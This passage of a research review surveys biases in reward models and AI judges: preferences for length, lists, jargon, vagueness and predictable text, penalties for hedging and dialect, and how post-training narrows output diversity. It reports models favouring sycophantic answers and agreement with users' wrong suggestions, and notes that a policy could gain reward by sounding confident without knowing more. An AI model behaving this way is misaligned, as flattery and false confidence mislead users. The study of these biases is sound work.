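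A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Their example for jargon is a pair of sentences about exercise and blood pressure, one plain and one full of medical terms. For list structure, they turn a sentence naming three benefits of exercise into three numbered points.

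Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the pairs. A language model that rewrites a text usually changes more than it was asked to, for example by smoothing the sentences, and a reward model might respond to those changes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The extra changes that GPT-4o tends to make then appear in both versions and mostly cancel out.

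This doesn't help when the feature adds new content. In the length example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who wants to start exercising could use that information, but GPT-4o removes it again when it shortens the answer. For vagueness, the instructions explicitly asked for different content, with one version touching on many aspects of the subject and the other explaining a single aspect in depth.

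Lists should be the easiest feature to separate from content, because numbering three points doesn't have to change them. However, the paper's printed prompt for removing list structure tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language instead. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, since the results for lists were too one-sided to come from pairs in which both versions had lists.

### Where reward models depart from people

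Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models trained on the Skywork data and three model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions for each feature. Three people also compared the two versions of each answer.

The paper reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model favors the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of most of the people. A skew other than 50 percent can be correct. If people choose the version with a list nine times out of ten, a model meant to predict their preferences should too.

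The reward models largely agreed with people about lists. They favored the list in 89.5 percent of pairs, about as often as people did, and their miscalibration was about 15 percent. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration was over 50 percent. The reward models favored the jargon version in 47.5 percent of pairs, close to half, whereas people chose it in 20.9 percent. The reward models favored the vague version in about 61 percent of pairs.

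On jargon, the reward models agreed with people no better than chance. If one chooser picks the jargon version at random 47.5 percent of the time and another picks it at random 20.9 percent of the time, they will disagree on about 49 percent of pairs. The models' scores therefore did not usefully predict which jargon people would accept. For lists, chance would produce about 19 percent disagreement, not much more than the actual 15 percent. The reward models had learned that people like lists, but there is little evidence that they could predict when people would prefer prose.

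The results for length and sycophancy fall in between. The reward models favored the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people favored it in 33.7 percent. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but disagreed with people on 41 percent of the pairs. The model judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from the training data. Lists won about two-thirds of the relevant comparisons in the Skywork data, and the people in the new test liked them too. The origin of the jargon result is less clear. Answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost in the training data, so the preference was already present there. But in ordinary answers, jargon often comes with real expertise, and the reward models apparently hadn't learned to separate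 the two. Most people rejected jargon when it came without added expertise.

Vagueness is a better example of a preference that arises during learning. Its correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the new test, but the reward models favored vague answers. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

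The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features. Among the pairs with a clear majority, all three people made the same choice on about 57 percent of the vagueness pairs, 42 percent of the list pairs, 32 percent of the jargon pairs and 16 percent of the length pairs, calculated from the agreement rates in the paper. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25 percent of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also declare a tie, as the participants could. People clearly preferred shorter answers overall, but which long answers they liked was close to random, and no reward model could have predicted it. Agreement was highest on vagueness, but the three people judging those pairs were the researchers, who knew what the test was for.

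### RM-Bench: wrong answers in a richer style

The exercise answers are all more or less true, so they can't show whether a reward model would choose style over correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RM-Bench*, to test this.

The paper's opening example is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct statement that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the statement wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding the empty phrase "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the wrong statement raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

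The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled it repeatedly until they had one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For safety, the right answer is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a helpful reply to a harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

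GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
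| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons and the wrong answer has it in the Hard ones, so a reward model that scored answers only on style would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best one overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 89.0 percent of Easy comparisons, 74.7 percent of Normal ones and 46.6 percent of Hard ones, where random guessing would score 50 percent. On Hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored only about 30 percent.

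A reward model can score below 50 percent and still take correctness into account. This model's Normal score is 1.08 in log odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula. The score rose by 1.0 when the right answer had the richer style and fell by 1.2 when the wrong answer had it. Richer style therefore affected the model's scores about as much as correctness did. This calculation is rough because each score averages over four very different subjects.

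A few models had the opposite bias. SOLAR, a chat model in the top 20, scored 57.5 percent on Easy comparisons and 69.4 percent on Hard ones, so it did better when the right answer was the plainer one.

Scoring correctness separately didn't solve the problem. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, a much larger model, rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right from wrong answers in safety, where their content differs greatly, but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Rating other qualities separately doesn't help a model score correctness if it can't detect the error.

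A model trained with DPO can score an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. In another comparison relevant to typicality bias, Liu and colleagues scored answers only by their probability under the trained model. This lowered average accuracy by 6 to 14 points across four training datasets, in two cases to below 50 percent. Dividing by the starting model's probability removes the credit an answer gets just for being familiar text, and the scores were evidently more accurate without that credit. Length probably accounts for part of the loss, because longer answers are less probable.

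### RM-Bench results from 2026

The models in the first round of tests are now old, but researchers still use some of them, and newer models trained on the same data behave similarly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the Skywork data, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Before any correction, it scored 87.6 percent on Easy comparisons, 70.6 percent on Normal and 42.4 percent on Hard.

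| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Safety: harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Safety: harmless requests | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |

Style had little effect on the reward model's choices for harmful requests, where it could easily distinguish a refusal from a dangerous answer. For code, it could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers even when their styles matched, so style decided many of the comparisons where the styles differed. Reviewers and model judges also seem to rely more on surface features when they understand the code less.

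In chat, by contrast, the reward model picked the right answer fairly often when the styles matched but still got most of the Hard comparisons wrong. This may be partly because the styles differ much more in chat. The right chat answers average 40 tokens in the short style and 351 in the detailed one, compared with 319 and 500 in mathematics.

That difference is also a weakness of the benchmark. GPT-4o made the short answers by summarizing the detailed ones, and cutting nine-tenths of a text inevitably removes content. The Hard chat comparisons often pair a brief correct answer with a full explanation that contains an error, and a reward model meant to predict overall helpfulness could reasonably score the explanation higher. A summary of a wrong answer could also leave out the error, which would make the Easy and Normal comparisons unfair. The low Hard scores in chat therefore reflect a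 preference for detail as well as for style. The Schrödinger's cat example doesn't have this problem, because the extra phrase adds no content.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports Hard scores of 44.6 to 60.0 percent for five open reward models before correction. These scores can't be compared with the 2024 scores to show that reward models have improved. Two of the five models were in the original test, and they scored about 10 and 13 points higher in the new paper. The models are presumably the same, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test or averaged the results.

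The same paper tests the models on pairs from Arena in which voters had chosen the plainer answer. The reward models scored the voters' choice higher in only 20 to 51 percent of these pairs. A small Skywork model from the newer V2 series, which had the highest score on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, did so in only 23 percent. But these pairs were selected because voters went against the usual preference for richer style. Some of those votes were probably careless or a matter of taste, and even an excellent predictor of the average voter would get many of them wrong.

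DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, scored much higher on Hard, at 80.2 percent, according to the benchmark's project page, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*. It scored 85.3 percent overall and 93.6 percent in mathematics. R1 works through a problem at length before giving its verdict, but it is also far larger than the reward models above, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Still, a judge that can solve the problem doesn't need to guess from the formatting, and current models solve problems considerably better than R1 does. Style is therefore likely to have the most influence on small, fast reward models and on questions that even a strong judge can't check.

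### Penalties for length and for doubt

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models. Four were recent, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. The fifth was an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had a small Llama model solve grade-school math problems many times, which produced a right and a wrong solution to each. The model then expanded the right solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, while the wrong solutions averaged 184. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution higher than the wrong one.

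| Reward model | Right solution at its original length | Right solution expanded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7 percent came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, made the opposite mistake and scored some wrong answers above right ones that were too wordy. The small Llama model may have introduced errors while expanding the solutions, in which case part of the penalty was justified. Some penalty for length is also reasonable, since a problem for schoolchildren doesn't need a 477-word solution, but a wordy right answer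 should still score higher than a wrong one.

The same newer models don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of question, their scores rose with answer length, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers may be better there. Even so, it makes little sense to call a reward model biased for or against length in general when the direction of the correlation can depend on the task.

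All five reward models penalized answers that expressed doubt. The researchers compared answers of the form "The answer is 12" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". On average, a right answer beat a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when it was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged right answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

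A hedge tells the reader how far to trust an answer, so the plain version should score higher when the answer is right and the hedged version should score higher when it is wrong. On those mathematics questions, the four newer models gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score less than 6 percent of the time. They gave the plain version of a right answer the higher score almost every time, even on questions where the reward model itself had failed to identify the right answer. The penalty for hedging therefore had little to do with whether doubt was justified. A policy trained against such a score can gain points by sounding sure, without learning anything about the subject.

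The bias was weaker on some other questions. On a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, the AllenAI model favored the hedged version of a wrong answer 63 percent of the time. The researchers also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label matched how well the reward model did on the question. The best correlation was 0.35, and the DeBERTa model showed essentially none.

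Two other biases have less to do with style. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the model favored agreeing with the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The order of the answer options also affected all five models, and the newer ones tended to do better when the right option came first than when it came last.

### Resemblance to a particular model's writing

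*One Bias After Another* also reported the weak correlations, described earlier, between reward scores and how closely a text resembles a particular language model's writing. On average, this resemblance explained only about 1 percent of the variance in how a reward model ranked the answers, but for some language models the figure was between 4 and 16 percent.

All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation between score and relative probability was 0.37 under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but −0.05 under Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model of its own size and family. These results don't fit well with the idea that reward models favor text resembling the writing of the model they were built from.

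The shared preference could come from the training data, if much of the text that won comparisons sounded like Qwen2.5-7B. It could also reflect quality, because the test used ordinary chatbot replies rather than counterfactual pairs. If text that sounds like Qwen2.5-7B is also clearer or more accurate, a good reward model should score it higher. The correlations are therefore an upper estimate of the effect of house style in this comparison, and most are small.

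### Dialect

Dialect is a clearer case than house style because it has no connection with whether an answer is right. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans, and what they call White Mainstream English. Machine translation produced some of the pairs, and people wrote others.

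The reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the texts in African American Language. They also often scored the mainstream version of a text higher, even when the text was a reply to a prompt in African American Language. A chatbot trained on such scores would therefore tend to answer those users in a different variety of English from their own.

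Machine translation into a dialect may produce a caricature of it, which a reward model could give a low score for being bad writing. The pairs written by people are important because they avoid this problem. A reply in mainstream English isn't always a mistake, since some users would find it patronizing if a chatbot imitated their dialect. But this concerns how a chatbot should talk, and doesn't justify lower accuracy on texts that people wrote in their own variety of English.

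Similarly, two model graders in the grading experiments took points off essays for informal language and non-native phrasing even when told to ignore them. Developers can at least put such instructions in a grader's prompt. A standard reward model only returns a number, so developers would have to change the model or its training data to correct the bias.

### Judges and predictable text

The tests so far concern features that a reader can name, whereas typicality bias is a general preference for predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) examines whether model judges such as GPT-4, which tend to favor their own answers, do so because those answers are familiar to them. It measures familiarity with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model.

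The judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. Judges may therefore favor their own writing largely because it is predictable to them, even if they don't recognize it as theirs. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar preference for predictable text in human annotators, but this comparison uses people as the baseline and finds a stronger preference in the judges. A developer who replaces annotators with a model judge could therefore make typicality bias stronger.

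In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi report a similar finding for fiction. They collected 100 short stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. People and one large open model rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as originality, surprise and fluency, without knowing who had written it.

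People rated the AI stories significantly higher than the other group on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated them significantly higher on all 11. It gave every AI story the maximum score on six qualities, including originality and creativity, so those scores couldn't distinguish one AI story from another.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
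|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

The judge tended to give lower ratings on every quality to stories that were less predictable to it. The correlation was weak for surprise and creativity but moderate for originality and novelty, where one would expect unpredictable text to score higher. For the human stories, the judge's ratings of surprise were essentially uncorrelated with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01).

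People showed the same tendency, but only weakly. The less predictable a story was under Llama 3 8B, the lower they tended to rate it on most qualities, and the strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness. Some unpredictable stories may just be badly written, and both people and the judge would be right to rate those lower. The sizes of the judge's and people's correlations aren't directly comparable, because the judge's used its own probabilities and people's used those of Llama 3 8B.

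The stories aren't counterfactual pairs either, because the human and AI stories answered different prompts and differed in much more than style. The human writers were also mostly hobbyists. But if the AI stories had been much better, people should have noticed too, and they found no significant difference on nine of the 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, so another model might show less of this bias or more. They call the bias self-preference, but the judge rated stories from five different models so highly that it seems to have favored AI writing in general. Its ratings were close to the maximum, so some gaps are small. On creativity, for example, the human stories scored 4.90 and the AI stories 5.00. Small gaps can still matter in training, because a developer who used this judge to choose between a human story and an AI story would nearly always get the AI story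 or a tie.

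## Training studies: whether models' writing becomes more uniform

A reward model's biases affect users only if training passes them on to the chatbot. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, followed two biases, for bold type and for lists, from the preference data to the finished model. (This is a different team from the one that proposed typicality bias.)

The researchers took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, deleted every pair that contained the feature in question, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always marked as better, and trained again. The table shows how often each reward model scored the formatted answer higher in 200 test pairs of the same kind.

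| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

None of these additions exceeded about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. Formatting was the only possible reason for the choice in each added pair, and all the pairs that could have shown a plain answer beating a formatted one had been deleted. Real preference data includes pairs in which the plain answer wins, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model can pick up a bias, but not how strong the bias usually is.

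Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both biases to train a chat model in three ways. In ordinary, offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the chat model learned from those pairs. Online DPO divided the prompts into three rounds, and the latest version of the model wrote the answers for each round. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also scores new answers from the model during training.

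Both online methods produced models that used bold type and lists more often than offline DPO did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the online DPO model already used them about as often as the offline model trained on 60,000, and it used them even more after later rounds. Online training compounds the effect because a model that writes more lists gives the reward model more lists to reward. When training started from a chat model that already tended to use bold type and lists, offline DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained without any of the added pairs.

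A small bias in the reward can therefore make the layout of a model's responses more uniform. This doesn't establish that their content becomes less varied too, because a model can put ten different arguments into ten bulleted lists.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety in meaning as well as wording. They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. The study covers 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, produced by three training routes.

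The Think route starts with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then uses DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The Instruct route takes the Think model after SFT and fine-tunes it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then has its own DPO and reinforcement learning stages. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, mostly with rewards that a program can check.

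Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which ranged from summaries and mathematics to fiction and contested questions about values. Four measures compared the 16 answers:

- how many different word sequences they used;
- how far apart they were in meaning, based on their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about);
- how often they contradicted one another, according to a classifier;
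- how many effectively different answers there were, from 1 if all were alike to 16 if none were.

The table gives the results for meaning, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

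The 38-point loss for Instruct is a net figure. Its SFT began from a model that had already lost 62 points, and training on the second round of examples recovered 24 of them. The broader data may explain the recovery, but retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might also restore some of its variety.

After supervised training by either route, 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers, down from 3.4 for the base model. Think lost the most diversity on value-laden questions, with a 78 percent drop from the base model on one set. Its answers there still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several points of view or incoherence.

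RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. In fiction it kept nearly all the base model's variety, but a model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 percent of the time for stories from Think and Instruct. Most readers would probably prefer one good story to 16 varied bad ones, though the judge may be biased toward AI-style writing.

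### More words, fewer ideas

The fiction results also show that the choice of variety measure matters. From the base model to the final Think model, the score for different word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only word sequences would conclude that training had made the model more inventive. But a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter and one about a clockmaker who discovers a hidden note can share few words and still have nearly the same plot.

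Some of the rise in vocabulary variety may be an artifact of how the models were sampled. The researchers ran every version at a fairly cautious sampling setting, lower than the one recommended for the base model, and base models tend to repeat themselves at such settings. The fall in variety of meaning is harder to explain this way, because repetition within an answer doesn't by itself make 16 answers differ from each other.

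Think models reason at length before they answer, which might have made their answers more alike. To test this, the team made the models answer directly. Accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly recovered on any task. The models learned to give less varied answers, and a user can't undo that by switching the reasoning off.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

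Some loss of variety is just improvement. If eight of a base model's 16 answers to a question are wrong, each in a different way, a model that always answers correctly will look much less diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks where a program can check the answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, that part of the loss can't come from removing errors.

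That part varied widely between tasks. It was 83 percent on a test of following exact instructions, such as a required number of words, and 57 to 64 percent in mathematics. On two sets of short Python problems, it was 38 percent and less than 10 percent. Nobody can make this calculation for fiction and questions about values, where narrowing worries people most, because they have no answer key.

Narrowing also makes it less useful to ask a model the same question several times. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model answering without its reasoning each solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems on the first try. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model but only 7 for the Think model, whose correct answers were half as diverse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common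 answer made every model less accurate. In theory, sharpening has the same effect, because a model that usually makes a particular mistake comes to make it every time.

### The training data came mostly from other models

Think lost 62 points when trained on examples written by other language models, so annotators' taste can't have caused that loss directly. It may have contributed indirectly, since developers had trained models such as GPT-4 on human preferences before anyone used their answers as training examples. But the student model was also imitating a narrow set of texts, which would narrow its output regardless of the taste that had shaped them.

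Karouzos and colleagues blame the use of only two teachers. That is plausible but not proven, because the routes also differ in subject matter, example format and order of training. The Karouzos team points out that Peeperkorn and colleagues, who studied narrative writing, saw the steepest drop at DPO instead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that, depending on the model and the data, SFT can make a model that is too uniform more varied or one that is too scattered less varied, bringing it closer to the variety of its examples.

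A more controlled experiment suggests that one-sided data narrows a model under any of the usual training methods. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with the training always favoring one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, even on topics the training hadn't covered. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly every new question after a small fraction of one pass through the data.

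The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, especially with a weaker KL penalty. Mostly they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. This experiment concerned values, not style, and its training signal was deliberately one-sided. If style behaves similarly, though, asking a narrowed model for an unconventional answer may not be enough to get one.

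### Predictable writers and their judges

Stories can be uniform without being predictable, as when a model keeps telling the same strange story. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured predictability. They had seven versions of two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write about 1,400 very short stories in total. They scored each story by its average surprisal per token under the base model of the other family.

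| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base (surprise per token) | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | – |

For Zephyr, this means the typical token's probability rose from about 0.12 to 0.21. In both families, nearly all of the change came at SFT. DPO very slightly lowered the probability that the outside model assigned to the stories, although each family's own trained model assigned them a higher probability than before. DPO seems to have moved the writing toward a style particular to each family, not toward text that language models in general would rate as probable.

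Professional writers are much less predictable than language models. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the opening of a published story and compared the author's next sentence with the model's. Measured by the model's own predictions, the author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, and the gap was wider for chat and reasoning models than for their base versions. A model's own sentences are easier for it to predict, but the gap remained when Sui used measures that largely cancel this advantage.

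Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly wanted to know whether the training that makes a model write predictably also makes it reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, using such a judge to train the next model could make that model's writing even more predictable. The researchers had each version pick the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other model family.

According to the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base version's. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten story prompts, and the data are still compatible with an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable text is hard to separate from a preference for one stage's writing.

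This weakens the idea that judges' preferences become more conventional with every generation in a feedback loop, at least for models of this size. But a constant preference can also sustain a loop, because it pushes in the same direction every round. OLMo-2's base model already favored the predictable story by about 2.5 points on an average pair, and training with a weak KL penalty can magnify even a preference that small. Narrow writing can also pass from one model to another without a judge when developers use one model's answers as SFT data for the other, as they did for Olmo 3.

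Preferring predictable stories is not always a mistake, either. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get Zephyr to write less predictable stories of equal quality. They raised the randomness for some stories and selected others from the less predictable ones in its ordinary output. When they rated eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six, and three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic.

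### Similarity across models in use

Different chatbots may give much the same answers to a request. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

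A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20 to 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still more similarity than different ideas would produce, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

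There is also no human baseline. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models mentioned a river in 80.5 percent of their answers, but people have been comparing time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Fiction offers better baselines, because researchers can compare AI stories with published ones. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts little more detailed than "write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. More than half featured a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

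One of the four models belongs to the Olmo 3 family, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The eleven words were rare in the text used to train the base model. The data for later stages included about 79,000 stories, and only 3.8 percent of them contained any of the words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the SFT data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data.

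That rise may mean preference training favored lighthouse stories, but the DPO count included only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the DPO data showed no preference for lighthouses. Many of the other stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers' efforts to avoid these left the model with the harmless stories.

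Models keep their favorite names even when the prompt is more elaborate. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages, each built around five given images or words. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time. In French, 16.6 percent of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7 percent of French babies.

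Models' favorite names differ and change over time. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracks the character names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen across successive Claude models. When prompts called for two characters, one version used both names 23 percent of the time, and the newest versions almost never did. Changes in the training data or method are a more likely cause than a fixed human taste for certain names, which wouldn't produce such swings.

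AI stories also resemble one another in plot and narration. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 10,000 human short stories with stories that five recent models wrote from matching premises. It described each story by features of its plot and narration, leaving out style. These features alone separated human from AI stories with a score of 93 out of 100. The AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, and they varied less than the human stories. Some of this difference is expected because many people wrote the human stories and only five models wrote the others, but someone who read only the models' stories would still get a narrower range.

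### People who write with AI

If a model gives the same good idea to a hundred writers, each story may improve while the stories become more alike. Experiments from 2024 point in this direction. Sui cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which help from a model reduced the variety of what people wrote as a group, though individual pieces could seem creative. Karouzos and colleagues cite two more experiments, one by Padmakumar and He on writing with a model and one by Anderson and colleagues on brainstorming with ChatGPT, in which users' ideas became less distinct from one another.

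These effects matter beyond the people involved, because what those people write can end up in the training data for later models. The cause is harder to infer from the effects, because any assistant that gives everyone similar suggestions would produce them, whether the similarity comes from annotators' taste, narrow examples or a popular source on the web.

### How much typicality bias explains

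Typicality bias should make preference training favor outputs that were already likely under the base model, an effect represented by the exponent γ. Evidence from open models only partly supports this. In the Think route, SFT removed 62 points of diversity and DPO removed 4. In the Instruct route, DPO accounted for 23 of the 66 points lost, about a third.

DPO's effect could be larger than a third in a model that had learned from broader examples, because DPO can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. But some of that third may not come from a preference for familiar text. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a weak KL penalty can make a model's output less varied by magnifying any difference in scores. In the Instruct route, reinforcement learning on checked answers removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on grade-school math, even though the reward didn't include anyone's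 preferences.

The fiction results are also hard to explain by typicality bias. DPO didn't make stories more predictable to a separate base model, and Zephyr's preference data came from GPT-4, not from people. Elias and his lighthouse were rare in the text used to train base models, so a preference for text that a base model rates as probable probably doesn't explain why they became common in models' stories.

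Narrow SFT data is the better-supported explanation for the loss of variety in meaning, at least for Olmo 3. A preference for conventional style most clearly affects layout. A few hundred biased pairs can shift a reward model's layout preferences, and online training enlarges the effect. Commercial chatbots may differ, but their developers don't publish how much human preference data they use or how heavily they train on it.

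The format experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of biased preferences, but Zhang and colleagues counted bold type and lists. They didn't measure how much the answers varied in meaning.

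## Experiments on whether style hides errors

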